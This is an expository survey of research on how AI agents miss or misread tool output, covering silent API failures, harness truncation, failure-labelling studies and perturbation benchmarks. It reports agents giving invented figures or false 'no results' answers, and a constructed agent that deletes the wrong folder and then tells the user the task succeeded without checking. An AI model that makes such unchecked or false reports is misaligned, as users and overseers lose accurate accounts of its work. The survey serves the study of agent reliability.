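A web service returns an HTTP status code, which works somewhat like an exit code. A status of 200 means that the server handled the request successfully, but it doesn't guarantee that the server understood every part of the request. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, demonstrate this with four calls to one commercial service for finding people by job and employer. The calls asked for vice presidents and, in three cases, limited the size of the company. All four returned status 200 with no error message:

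| Call | Number of employees | Seniority | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `51,200` | `vp` | 28,417 |
| 2 | `51,200` | `vice_president` | 0 |
| 3 | `51-200` | `vp` | 160,884 |
| 4 | (no limit) | `vp` | 160,884 |

The service expects `vp` for the job and a comma in the range, so the first call worked. In the second call, the service didn't recognize `vice_president` and returned nothing. An agent could easily report that companies of this size have no vice presidents.

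The third result is easier to misread, because a careful agent may be suspicious of an empty result but probably won't be of a long list of plausible names. This call used a hyphen instead of the comma, and the service returned exactly as many results as it did with no limit on company size. It had evidently ignored the limit, so most of the 160,884 people work at companies outside the range.

#### How the study detected silent failures

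No single response reveals these failures, so Li and colleagues compared three versions of each call. Call *C* leaves out the parameter under test (here, the number of employees), call *A* gives it a valid value, and call *B* gives it an altered one, such as a synonym or a different separator. The researchers reduced each response to a signature, *sig*, made up of the number of results and a fingerprint of the first five. They then classified call *B* as follows:

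- If the service or the software in front of it rejects *B*, the failure is honest.
- If *sig(B) = sig(A)*, the service understood the altered value.
- If *B* returns nothing and *A* returns something, the failure is a silent empty result.
- If *sig(B) = sig(C)*, the service silently dropped the parameter.
- If *B* matches neither, the service silently interpreted the value as something else.

In the table, calls 1, 3 and 4 correspond to *A*, *B* and *C*. The data is live, and one query returned 3,216,043 results and then 3,216,042 two calls later, so the researchers ran *C* twice and allowed for small differences. They also excluded any parameter for which *A* and *C* gave the same result. Such a parameter may have no effect on that particular query, but it's also possible that the service may always ignore it, so the exclusion could hide some silent failures.

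#### How often services fail silently

The researchers scored 219 altered calls to services from 27 companies. The results depended most on where the service's documentation stated the permitted values. Some services list them in a schema, a machine-readable description that software can use to check a request before sending it, while others mention them only in prose. Excluding calls that the service interpreted correctly anyway, all 111 bad values for machine-checkable parameters produced an explicit error, while 44 of 61 bad values for other parameters failed silently.

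The researchers reached every service through Monid, an intermediary that checks requests against the schema. Monid raised 110 of the 111 honest errors, and those requests never reached the companies' servers. The contrast therefore doesn't show that the first group's servers report errors more reliably. An agent that calls the same services directly might get silent failures from them too. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with the organization that runs Monid, and the services they tested are not a random sample.

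They also examined 2,501 public descriptions of web services from an independent directory. Only 15.2% of the 721,320 parameters had any rule that software could check, and 40.1% of the descriptions stated in prose at least one rule that the schema left out. These figures indicate how many services could fail in this way, not how many do.

The researchers then gave ordinary search tasks to twelve models. One service's description of its department field gave only one of the eighteen accepted values, "executive", as an example. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a value that silently returned nothing. When the researchers put the full list into the schema, this happened in 0 of 89 attempts.

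In another test, the models could see the results and try again before answering. The agent tried a different value in only 11 of the 94 runs that ended with an empty result, and none of those attempts found the missing records. Agents looking for information security staff tried terms such as "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the service's term was `it`. One agent removed the filter and got 42,619,384 records, which no longer answered the question. Most final answers contained some hedge, but 41% of the 94 stated that no such people existed and 12% gave an invented figure.

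The three-call method can't detect every wrong result. A car listing service described its condition field as "used or new" but also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for `used` in all 23 attempts and got a plausible list of the wrong cars. The request was valid and the service returned the right results for it, so only someone who knew the original task could spot the problem.

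#### Missing records in scientific tools

Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, found similar problems in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific databases and tools for agents. They looked for calls that appeared to succeed but returned incomplete or unclear information with no warning. After checking 198 test cases on 15 tools by hand, they confirmed 91 such failures. The most common type was missing data or fields, with 38 occurrences.

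An agent in ToolUniverse reaches a database through the database's own programming interface (API) and a wrapper, which is code that connects the API to the agent. Singh and colleagues traced 52 of the failures to the API, 25 to the wrapper, and only a few to the agent's interpretation of what it received.

ClinicalTrials.gov, a register of medical studies, shows "No Results Posted" on its website when a study has not reported its outcomes. The agent instead received a success status and an empty list, which could also mean that the call had missed the outcomes. In another case, the agent got an empty result because it searched the register for "FDAAA 801 violations" instead of the correct term, "FDAAA 801". The tool for EMDB, a database of more than 61,000 molecular structure records, returned at most 1,000 records per search, so the agent could mistake a truncated list for a complete one.

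The researchers used a language model to find likely problems in the documentation and then wrote test cases to trigger them, so the 91 failures don't mean that 46% of calls to such tools fail. The counts are more useful as a guide to where information goes missing. In most of these failures, the missing information never reached the agent, so reading the output more carefully would not have helped.

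### How harnesses cut long output

The harness can also remove information. Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, and long outputs cost money, so many harnesses shorten them. Bai, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as Files*, give the rule for a harness they built to search large collections of linked records. If *y* is the full output, |*y*| its length and *B* the display limit, the model sees:

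```
view(y) = y                          if |y| ≤ B
view(y) = head(y) + n + tail(y)      if |y| > B
```

Here `head(y)` is the beginning of the output, `tail(y)` is the end, and `n` is a notice, or truncation marker. This harness saves the full output to a file and includes the file's path and the output's full size in the notice, so the agent can search the missing part later.

Limits on output length differ greatly between harnesses. According to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), mini-SWE-agent, a small harness for coding agents, trims each result to its head and tail at 10,000 characters. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) examines the code of seven agent frameworks. One of them, smolagents, deletes the middle of any result longer than 20,000 characters, while a function in another, langchain-core, keeps only the first 500. SWE-agent allows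 100,000 characters by default, according to *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026). A 50,000-character log could therefore reach the model whole in SWE-agent but lose 99% of its text in the langchain-core function.

Some harnesses divide the output into pages. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), the agent sees the first 20,000 characters and can request the rest in segments of 15,000. Others replace the output with a summary. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that reduces most results to 50 to 200 characters and cuts error messages to 200. That could remove the evidence an agent needs most. In the Cursor cases, the unexpected paths and the amount of error text were the clues that a deletion had gone wrong.

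#### When the important file is in the middle

In a constructed example, a harness cuts tool output longer than 10,000 characters down to the first 5,000 and the last 5,000. An agent has to create payment settings for a project if the project doesn't already have them. The agent lists the project's files in alphabetical order. There are 400 paths of 50 characters each, including line breaks, so the full output is 20,000 characters long.

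The agent sees paths 1 to 100, a notice that the harness has left out 10,000 characters, and paths 301 to 400. The existing payment settings are in `./services/payments/settings.yml`, path 230, so the agent doesn't see them. It concludes that the project has none and writes a new file at the same path, overwriting the existing settings.

This is a misreading because the notice shows that the list is incomplete. The paths are in alphabetical order, so if path 100 is in `./docs` and path 301 is in `./tests`, everything in `./services` must be in the missing part. Running `ls services/payments` would have revealed the file. Without the harness's notice, the agent would have had much less reason to check.

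If the important line is equally likely to be anywhere in an output of length *L*, and *L* is greater than *B*, the chance that the harness hides it is roughly 1 − *B*/*L*. That is 50% in this example and 90% for an output of 100,000 characters. The chance is lower for many programs because they print the most useful information at one end. Test runners usually finish with a summary, which is a good reason to keep the tail. File listings and search results have no such pattern.

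A harness that truncates output by character count can also cut a line in two. If the cut falls partway through `./config.local.yml`, the agent may see `./config` and mistake it for a complete path.

#### Cutting structured data

Where the output is cut matters even more when a tool returns structured data, such as JSON, a text format that stores values under named fields. Sehgal and colleagues measured this in their own agent, which searches recordings of system activity for the causes of computer faults. Their harness kept only the beginning of long results. Over 720 runs, it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, and every cut left invalid JSON.

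The fields always came in the same order, so the harness kept removing the same information. In the cut results, one list near the beginning reached the model in 99.3% of calls, while another near the end reached it in 4.7% of 742 calls. In a recording from a real deployment, the later list had 128 records, including the ones that pointed to the fault, and none of them reached the model. An agent could have noticed the missing closing brackets, but it couldn't have known which records the harness had removed.

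Losing the data didn't always lead to a wrong answer. Sehgal and colleagues changed the truncation rule while keeping the model, tools and tasks the same. The agent found the cause in 15 of 15 runs with the harmful rule and 14 of 15 without it. However, with the harmful rule it needed a median of 68 tool calls instead of 53, because it had to find the same information in other ways. The faulty process was also the most active one, so it appeared near the top of many other results.

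When they repeated the comparison on the recording from the real deployment, where the faulty process did not stand out, the agent succeeded in 3 of 6 runs without truncation and 0 of 5 with it. This fits the idea that truncation does the most harm when the agent has no other way to find the answer, but eleven runs on a single recording are too few to establish it.

### What agents do after a cut

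An agent that notices a truncation marker can request the missing part or run a narrower command. Kumar and Pandey searched 600 published runs of coding agents for these markers and the actions that followed them. The runs used two open-weight models and two harnesses, OpenHands and SWE-agent. Markers appeared in only 518 of 56,164 tool outputs (0.92%), but 367 of the 600 runs contained at least one.

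In 468 cases, the truncation marker came with advice, such as to narrow the search with `grep -n`, and the agent's next action narrowed the query in 76.9% of them. The other 50 markers contained only a notice that text was missing, and the agent narrowed the query after 44.0% of them. No agent repeated the identical command.

The advice may well have helped, but this comparison uses existing logs in which the advice was not randomly assigned. The two kinds of marker may have come from different harnesses or followed different commands, some of which are easier to narrow. The 44.0% also has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, because the smaller group contains only 50 markers. To isolate the effect of the advice, researchers would have to cut the same outputs at the same places and randomly choose which markers include the advice.

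Kumar and Pandey did not measure whether a narrower query recovered the missing text, and it doesn't always. The collection also leaves out runs that reached their maximum number of steps, so agents that got stuck rereading a huge log may be missing from the count.

Agents seem much less likely to request the next page of a long result. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) studied logs from software that connects coding agents to services such as issue trackers and code hosts. Responses exceeded 8,000 tokens (units of text, often shorter than a word) in 37% of calls to one tool and 28% of calls to another. The agents could request the rest of a shortened response, but the researchers found no case in which one did.

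This result comes from one piece of software, and the researchers did not test it on their two outside datasets. It is compatible with Kumar and Pandey's finding, because an agent that runs a narrower search never requests a second page. But Petrova and colleagues report that after a truncated response, agents went straight to their next reasoning or editing step. If that is typical, saving the rest of the output for an agent to read later will often make no difference.

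The contents of the first page then matter a great deal. In a separate test, Petrova and colleagues gave five models a software problem and a list of files that always included the one to change. Reordering the lists so that this file came first more often made little difference. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, chose correctly 94.0% of the time with the original order and 93.8% with the improved one. The models could find the right file anywhere in the list. However, a simple keyword search left out the right file in 221 of the full set of 500 problems. An agent given one of those lists would see plausible files and no sign that the right one was missing.

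Truncation can also mislead anyone who later investigates a run. *Harness or Model?* (2026) tried to test whether lowering the output limit from 100,000 bytes to 30,000 changed the cost of coding agents. The logs had kept only the first 2,000 characters of each tool result, so the researchers couldn't tell whether any output had reached the lower limit, and they reported the test as inconclusive. Such logs would also make misreadings hard to identify, because the agent may have seen a line that is missing from the log. Judging the agent's reading requires a record of both the tool's full output and the text the harness passed on.

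## Finding and counting misreadings in failed runs

Accident reports give some idea of how agents misread output, but not how often. To count misreadings, someone has to read many failed runs in full and decide what went wrong in each. Researchers call the full, ordered record of a run's messages, tool calls and tool outputs a trajectory. A trajectory can contain a dozen errors, so without a shared procedure two people can easily blame different steps for the failure.

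### Labelling a failed run

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, labelled 170 failed trajectories. Their method suits the study of misreadings with one addition, a written comparison between the output and the agent's reading of it:

1. Mark every error, including those the agent later corrected. Note the step number, what happened and why it was wrong.
2. Find the critical failure, which is the earliest error from which the agent did not recover.
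3. Write down what the relevant output said and, separately, what the agent took it to say. Use the agent's own words if there are any. Otherwise infer its belief from its next action, and record that this is an inference.
4. Choose the category.

Comparing the two notes largely decides the category. If they differ and the output was clear to anyone who knew its format, the agent misread it. If they agree, the agent read the output correctly and the error was in the plan or the command. If the output fits two states of the world and the agent assumed one of them, its mistake was not checking. If nothing in the trajectory shows what the agent believed, any label other than "undetermined" would be a guess.

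People who mark every error before deciding which one caused a run to fail are less likely to blame the first thing that looks wrong. Barke and colleagues describe a run by Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which a coordinating agent directs others that browse the web, read files and run code. Who&When, an earlier dataset of failed runs, attributes the failure to step 3, where the web agent could not get the documents it needed. But the coordinator recovered by switching to the file agent. That agent saved a paper in one place and then, at step 33, tried to open it at a path that didn't exist. The run never recovered from this second error, so step 33 is the critical failure.

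The comparison also helps classify the error. The agent had saved the paper under a long path based on its web address, but the path it tried to open ended in `path_to_july_2020_paper.pdf`. That looks like a placeholder the agent made up rather than a misreading of the real path. The researchers labelled it as invented information.

### A delete command without quotation marks

In a constructed example, an agent has to delete a folder called `old logs`. It runs `ls`, and the harness returns:

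```
logs
notes.txt
old logs
```

The agent writes, "I'll remove the folder 'old logs'," and runs `rm -rf old logs`. Because the name isn't quoted, the shell splits it at the space and passes `rm` two names, `old` and `logs`. Nothing called `old` exists, and the `-f` option suppresses the error message. `rm` deletes `logs`, which the user wanted to keep, prints nothing and returns an exit code of zero. The agent tells the user that the old logs are gone.

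The agent read the listing correctly and made the right plan, but it made an error in writing the command. The written comparison rules out a misreading, because the listing showed a folder called `old logs` and the agent's own words show that it read that name correctly. Someone who knew only the result could think the agent had misread the listing, since it contained two similar names and the agent deleted the wrong folder.

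The same command would get a different label if the agent's notes were different. If the agent had written, "There are two folders to remove, `old` and `logs`," it would have misread the listing. If it had written nothing, the label would be "undetermined".

The agent made another error later, when it reported to the user without listing the folder again. `rm -rf` prints nothing whether it deletes the right folder, the wrong one or none at all, so the agent had no basis for its report. If it had listed the folder, noticed the loss and restored `logs` from a backup, the missing quotation marks would still count as an error but not as the critical failure.

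The two deletions reported on the Cursor forum follow this pattern. A badly quoted path started each deletion, and any misreading of the error messages came afterwards. A count of critical failures would therefore record two badly written commands and no misreadings, even if the agent could have limited the damage by reading the messages correctly.

### Nine causes of failure in 170 runs

The trajectories that Barke and colleagues labelled came from four sources:

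- 39 were from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers. The researchers ran GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 115 online shopping tasks and kept the runs that failed.
- 42 were from Flash, a system that diagnoses faults in cloud services.
- 44 were from Magentic-One.
- 45 were from two earlier collections, MAST and Who&When.

Three annotators started without fixed categories. They described each error in a few words, merged similar descriptions, and continued until new runs stopped producing new kinds of failure. They then fixed the definitions and went back over the runs they had already examined. They labelled the 45 runs from the earlier collections only afterwards, which tested whether the categories worked on unfamiliar material. The labelling took 62.5 hours, or 20 to 24 minutes per run. The Magentic-One runs alone contained 295 errors.

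The paper reports the critical failures as percentages for each source. Converted into runs and added up, they come to:

| Category | What went wrong | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of tool output | The agent drew a wrong conclusion from a tool's output or another agent's message | 52 |
| Instruction or plan adherence | The agent had the right goal but skipped, reordered or added steps | 41 |
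| Under-specified user intent | The agent lacked information and did not obtain it | 21 |
| Invention of new information | The agent relied on a claim with no basis in its input | 17 |
| Intent–plan misalignment | The agent misunderstood the goal and planned for the wrong one | 13 |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy, login page or similar barrier stopped the agent | 10 |
| System failure | The agent could not reach a tool | 8 |
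| Intent not supported | The agent had no tool for the request | 6 |
| Invalid invocation | A tool rejected the agent's call as malformed | 1 |

The total is 169, because the percentages for the earlier collections leave one run without a category.

Misinterpretation of tool output was the largest category, at about 31% of the 170 runs. Its share was 20.5% in τ-bench, 33.3% in Flash, 34.1% in Magentic-One and 33.3% in the earlier collections. Missing information from the user was the most common problem in τ-bench, at 33.3%.

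#### Where the borders lie

Misreadings and planning errors were about equally common if failures of instruction or plan adherence count as planning errors. Agents misread output in 52 runs, compared with 13 runs of "intent–plan misalignment", but that category covers only agents that misunderstood what the user wanted. An agent that understood the goal and then skipped a necessary step belongs under instruction or plan adherence, which has 41 runs. Most of those failures presumably also happened when the agent was choosing an action. Adding all 41 to the 13 gives 54 runs.

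The misinterpretation category is broader than misreading ambiguous output. An annotator must answer yes to three questions to assign it. Did the agent receive output relevant to the decision? Did it state or imply a conclusion based on that output? Does the conclusion contradict the output, leave out a crucial part, or contain a clear error of calculation or logic? An agent that adds up a column of prices incorrectly meets all three conditions, even if the prices are clear.

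Some misreadings may be labelled as other kinds of error. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinator treated a PDF as downloaded when it wasn't, and the researchers labelled this as invention. If the coordinator did so because it misread a tool message, the run belongs with the misreadings.

The unquoted delete command doesn't fit well into any category in this scheme. "Invalid invocation" applies only when the tool reports an error, such as a missing argument, but `rm -rf old logs` is a valid command that does the wrong thing. The closest category is plan adherence, because it includes unplanned actions. This gap may help explain why the table has only one invalid invocation, and it means the table can't show how often agents write valid but wrong commands.

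#### How well the annotators agreed

To check the labels, all three annotators independently labelled the same 30 runs. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the proportion of runs on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the proportion on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random while using each label as often as they actually did. If they agreed on 27 of 30 runs and would agree on 20% by chance, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 0.88. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

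The three pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90. Barke and colleagues report a mean of 0.89, although these rounded values average 0.90. Agreement was high, but with only 30 runs, one more disagreement would lower a pair's kappa by about 0.04. The sample also left out the earlier collections. The annotators had themselves developed the categories on the other three sources, so people new to the scheme would probably agree less.

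Agreement among annotators also doesn't show that the categories are right. If the definition of misinterpreting tool output includes miscounts, three careful people will all label a miscount that way.

### Checking an agent's statements against the output

Because labelling by hand is slow, Barke and colleagues also built a program, AgentRx, to find the critical failure automatically. It first has a language model write constraints, which are conditions that a correct run should satisfy. Some constraints come from the tool descriptions and the task's rulebook, if there is one, and others come from the user's request and the run so far.

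Each constraint has a guard, which determines whether it applies at a given step, and an assertion, which determines whether the step satisfies it. AgentRx checks the trajectory step by step, skips constraints that don't apply and records every violation with the evidence for it. Ordinary code can check simple conditions, such as whether two numbers match, and a language model checks the rest. A second model then reads the trajectory, the list of violations and the yes-or-no questions for each category, and names the critical step and its category. It can disregard violations it judges irrelevant.

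In the paper's main example, an agent looks up a product in an online shop and tells the customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. AgentRx generates a constraint called `TSHIRT_COUNT_MATCHES`, which counts the available options in the tool's output and compares the result with the agent's number. The two numbers don't match, so the violation shows the step where the agent went wrong.

This works because a program can calculate the correct number of T-shirts from the output. If the output is ambiguous, such as an empty result that could mean "no matches" or "wrong folder", the agent's statement may be false without contradicting the output. A constraint could catch that error only by using other information, such as a later listing.

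The program's labels were much less reliable than the annotators'. With GPT-5 as the judge, AgentRx found the exact critical step in 42.7% of τ-bench runs, about 36% of Magentic-One runs and 61.5% of runs from the earlier collections. Without the constraints, the same judge found it in 29.9%, 32.6% and 51.9% of runs, respectively. The figure for Flash was higher, at 82.5%, but half of its runs had three steps or fewer.

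On τ-bench, AgentRx correctly labelled all eight misinterpretations in each of three attempts, but it put all 13 runs with under-specified intent into other categories. If any of those 13 were labelled as misinterpretations, a count based on AgentRx's labels would be too high.

The list of violations can also mislead the judge. In the run where the coordinator wrongly believed it had a PDF, the violations drew the judge's attention to a real safety block at step 51. The judge blamed the block for the failure, but the cause was the coordinator's false belief, which arose much earlier.

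The researchers also ran AgentRx on all 1,022 trajectories in MAST. Failures to follow the plan were the most common category overall, and misinterpretation was prominent only in some of the agent systems. This ranking differs from the one in the hand-labelled runs. Either the mix of systems or the judge's mistakes could explain the difference.

### When the output was clear

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, studied 142 failed runs by three OpenAI models on five benchmarks. They divided each task into subtasks and labelled the first one to fail. For example, changing a booking to the cheapest flight involves finding the customer's profile, looking up the reservation, choosing the cheapest alternative and changing the booking. If the agent chooses the wrong flight, the third subtask is labelled as the failure, even though the customer only sees the wrong booking at the end. They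 did not count errors that the agent corrected without affecting the result, whereas Barke's group marked every error before choosing the critical one.

One of their six categories is "tool output processing failure", in which the agent has the information it needs but uses it incorrectly. According to the paper's text, this category accounted for 25% of GPT-4.1's failures on airline tasks, 67% on retail tasks and 33% on customer management tasks.

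These percentages don't match the paper's own table of counts, which gives 5 of 12 airline failures (42%), 5 of 11 retail failures (45%) and 1 of 6 customer management failures (17%). The text also attributes 88% of retail failures to misused information and 45% to running out of turns or tokens, which can't both be true if each failure has only one label. The counts are probably more reliable. Across all five benchmarks, they give 14 of 53 failures, or 26%.

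That is close to the 31% in AgentRx, but almost none of these cases seem to involve ambiguity. Song and colleagues divide them into comparisons (33%), calculations (25%), retrieving a particular item (25%) and sorting (17%). In one example, an agent collected all the right handling times for customer service cases but miscalculated the average.

When the researchers then gave the model only the information it needed for the operation it had got wrong, such as the list of times to average, it consistently got the answer right. They concluded that the model could do the operation but that the instructions, messages and earlier outputs in a long run distracted it.

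This is good evidence against a simple lack of ability. It is weaker evidence for distraction, because whoever wrote the shorter prompt had also picked out the relevant numbers and told the model what to do with them. In the original run, the agent had to find those numbers among other data and recognize that an average was needed, and it might have failed at either step.

Changing the tools had a similar effect. When Song and colleagues had the tools return some precalculated results, such as products sorted by price, these failures fell from five to one on retail tasks and from five to two on airline tasks. But the researchers had designed the changes after studying failures on the same tasks. With all their changes in place, success rates rose by an average of 11.8 percentage points on those tasks and 7.0 on tasks they had set aside.

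Some cases closer to ambiguous output are in a different category, which Song's group calls navigation failures. On the medical benchmark, where this category made up 10 of GPT-4.1's 11 failures, the tool for retrieving patient records returned only part of a patient's history by default, and the agent often carried on as if it had everything. If the output contained any sign that records were missing, the agent misread it; otherwise, the agent failed to check. On the file system benchmark, 3 of 13 failures came from agents that were wrong about which folder they were in, and some of those may also have started with a misread output.

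### Studies that draw the categories differently

*FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) has a category called "incorrect retrieval from complex tool outputs", and its list of causes is useful for labelling trajectories by hand. The agent may state something that differs from the output, miscount, choose the wrong item when the right one is present, miss relevant data, attribute data to the wrong person or thing, or copy a wrong value such as an ID or date.

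Misreading tool output was not the main problem for the agents tested, which used open-weight Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. On τ-bench, GPT-4o labelled most of the failures as policy violations or "contextual misinterpretation", which means that the agent misunderstood the user rather than the tool output. When GPT-4.1 mini repeated the labelling, the same two categories were again the most common.

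One of their examples contains an ambiguous error message. An agent tried to send a text to Frank, giving the sender's name as "user". The tool returned "Sender or receiver does not exist". The agent asked the user to confirm the recipient's name, and the user did. The agent then tried again with the same sender, then added Frank's phone number, and later his email address. It never questioned the sender's name, and the task failed.

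Under the labelling procedure, this run contains two different mistakes. The error message could have meant a wrong sender or a wrong recipient, and at first the agent checked only one of them. That was a poor check but not a misreading. The second mistake came after the user had confirmed Frank's name. The sender was then the obvious remaining cause, so the error was no longer ambiguous, but the agent kept adding details about Frank. In a second version, with two extra agents to plan and check each step, the agent asked for both names. The user replied that the sender was Grace, and the message went through.

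#### Groups of agents that debate

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed debates in which several agents discussed a question and tried to agree on an answer. The questions covered subjects such as finance, medicine and programming. A language model labelled the errors, and one debate could have several labels.

Only 14 debates (0.4%) got the label "tool/evidence output misread". In another 300 (9%), agents ignored a relevant result or failed to share it. The share of misreadings is far below AgentRx's 31% for at least two reasons: these agents mostly exchanged arguments and made little use of tools, and the category boundaries are different. A further 715 debates have the label "evidence retrieval or mapping failure", which includes connecting the evidence to the wrong person or the wrong part of the question.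 Annotators using Barke's definitions might well count some of those as misinterpretations.

To test the labels, three people annotated 200 of the failed debates. Their Jaccard agreement on the detailed categories, meaning the number of labels they had in common divided by the number any of them used, was 0.73. Unlike kappa, this measure doesn't correct for chance. The automatic labels matched the humans' final labels fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.84 out of 1, where F1 penalizes both missed and false labels. But if only 14 debates in 3,211 contain a misreading, a random sample of 200 will contain about one, so the test gives almost no information about whether the model recognizes misreadings.

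Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 debates that ended with the correct answer. Errors in using tools or evidence were about as common there (39%) as in the failed debates (38%). The failed debates differed in how often agents held on to a wrong interpretation after someone had corrected it (60%, compared with 8% of successful debates). The researchers used a different prompt to label the successful debates, so small differences mean little. Still, a study limited to failures would have missed many errors that other agents corrected.

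#### Errors that cause other errors

In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) object to giving each failed run a single cause. They studied 148 runs from the TRAIL collection and 393 from MAST, each labelled with several errors, and looked for errors that tend to lead to others.

For a pair of error types *A* and *B*, they calculated how often *A* came first when both occurred, and how much more common *B* was in runs that contained *A*:

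Δ = *P*(*B* | *A*) − *P*(*B* | no *A*)

To test whether an error *A* caused a later error *B*, the researchers had a language model rewrite the faulty step to remove *A*. They let the run continue from there and checked whether *B* still appeared. In TRAIL, for example, correcting formatting errors reduced later failures to keep track of context.

A similar test for misread output would be valuable, but this version would miss much of the damage because Hou and colleagues kept all later tool outputs as they were in the original run. An agent that misreads a listing usually goes on to run a wrong command, which produces a different output. Correcting the misreading while keeping the old outputs would leave the agent with results from a command it no longer had any reason to run.

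The study shows how hard it is to label several errors at once, though it gives no count of misread outputs. Guided by the links between errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved the best F1 score, 42 out of 100, on TRAIL's general assistant tasks. Its accuracy at giving both the right category and the right location was 15%.

#### Models from 2026

Most of these trajectories come from old models. In *EGOUSEBENCH*, Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. Their agents use simulated shopping, video and map websites, usually with video from a camera worn by the user. The user might ask for more of the tortillas on the kitchen counter, and the agent has to find the right product and put it in the cart.

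The researchers classified 604 failed runs by Terra, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5-27B. A language model assigned most of the categories, and a person decided the unclear cases. The category closest to misreading is the perception error, in which an agent acts on a detail contradicted by video it has already received. These errors involve misreading images, so they are weak evidence about how agents misread command output.

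Another category, linking, covers failures to match a description or an object in the video to a suitable item on the website. It accounted for 90.2% of failures when the agent had complete written instructions and no video. Some of these agents may have misread a product listing, while others may never have found the right product because they searched badly. Both get the same label, so the misreadings can't be counted separately.

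The main cause of failure also depended on the model. When the video arrived during the task, the most common problem for Terra and DeepSeek was failing to keep track of what the user wanted, which accounted for 45.7% of their failures. For Kimi and Qwen it was linking, at 50.0%. The 20.5% that Barke's group found for GPT-4o on τ-bench may therefore be a poor guide to how a current model fails on the same tasks.

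### From a share of failures to a rate

These percentages divide the number of misreadings by the number of failed runs, so they don't measure how likely an agent is to misread an ambiguous output. The ratio can rise even as an agent gets better at reading. Suppose an older agent fails 40 tasks out of 100, 12 of them because of a misreading, and a newer agent fails 10 out of 100, 5 of them because of a misreading. The share rises from 30% to 50%, although misreadings caused fewer than half as many failures for the newer agent.

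Multiplying the share of failures due to misreadings by the failure rate gives a more useful number, the share of all runs that fail because of a misreading. In AgentRx, GPT-4o failed 39 of 115 τ-bench tasks, and misinterpreted output was the critical failure in 8 of those 39, or 7% of all runs. This calculation isn't possible for the other sources in AgentRx, because they include only failed runs.

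This 7% leaves out misreadings that the agent corrected, those that did no harm, and those that followed another fatal error. It also includes mistakes agents made when the output was clear. To give the probability of a misreading, the denominator has to be the number of times an agent received an ambiguous output, whether or not the run succeeded. The *AGIBenchmark* test of unconfirmed bookings and refunds has this kind of denominator, but it recorded only what the agents did.

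Ordinary logs could provide the right denominator, but only with a lot of labelling. Suppose 2% of tool outputs are ambiguous and an agent misreads 10% of those. One output in 500 would then be misread, and an annotator would have to check about 25,000 outputs to find 50 examples. Researchers who insert the ambiguous output themselves need far fewer runs and know where to look for the error.

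## Testing agents on altered tool output

In a perturbation benchmark, researchers take tasks the agent can already do, change only what a tool returns, keep the correct answers the same and measure how far the success rate falls. If an agent completes 90 of 100 tasks with the original output and 60 with the altered output, the drop is 30 percentage points, or a third of the original rate. The model, harness and instructions stay the same, so apart from chance, the altered output must have caused the drop.

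An agent can fail an altered task by chance, so researchers need to rerun the original tasks as well as the altered ones. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing any given task. If researchers keep only the tasks it completed once and rerun them unchanged, it will still fail about 10% of them.

*AgentPerturb* (2026) used this kind of pairing to test ten recent models on tasks from two existing benchmarks, with twelve kinds of change. Success fell by an average of 21.8% of the original rate on one benchmark and 26.4% on the other. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the original tasks of the first benchmark, but Qwen's score fell almost three times as much when the tasks changed. The averages combine all twelve kinds of change, so they don't show how much altered tool output contributed to the drop.

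Even when a benchmark isolates the effect of tool output, a drop in score is evidence of misreading only if the correct answer still follows from the altered text. If the alteration removed the answer, an agent that read the text correctly would fail too.

### How ToolRobustBench works

In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) compared altered output with three other kinds of change. They wrote 40 small tools for jobs such as checking the weather, planning a route or searching a database, and randomly chose 16 for the main experiment. The tools run locally and always return the same result for the same input, so changes in a live service can't affect the scores.

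In one task, a user asks for the metro route from a hotel to an expo, "not just the time". The agent should choose `calculate_route` over the similar `estimate_travel_time`, fill in the origin, destination and means of transport, and report that the route is 9 km long and takes 22 minutes.

The benchmark has four families of changes, divided into 14 subtypes:

- Interface changes (three subtypes) give tools unfamiliar names, vaguer descriptions or close lookalikes.
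- Request changes (four) make the user's message indirect, incomplete, distracting or contradictory.
- Output changes (four) alter what the tool returns.
- Runtime changes (three) introduce timeouts, unstable results and unclear error reports.

Every subtype comes in light, medium and heavy versions. With seven models and 48 tasks for each combination, the number of records is:

7 × [(4 × 48) + (14 × 3 × 48)] = 15,456

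The first term in the brackets counts the unaltered tasks, which each model did once per family, and the second counts the altered tasks.

The output family matters most here. The examples in this table are constructed from the benchmark's definitions, using the metro route:

| Subtype | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (Original) | None | `{"distance_km": 9, "duration_min": 22}` |
| Structure noise | Rename, reorder or nest fields | `{"trip": {"mins": 22, "km": 9}}` |
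| Missing evidence | Remove fields or cut the result short | `{"distance_km": 9}` |
| Corruption | Insert stale, conflicting or wrong values | `{"distance_km": 9, "duration_min": 35}` |
| Competing evidence | Add other candidates or misleading notes | The original record, plus a second route of 11 km and 20 minutes |

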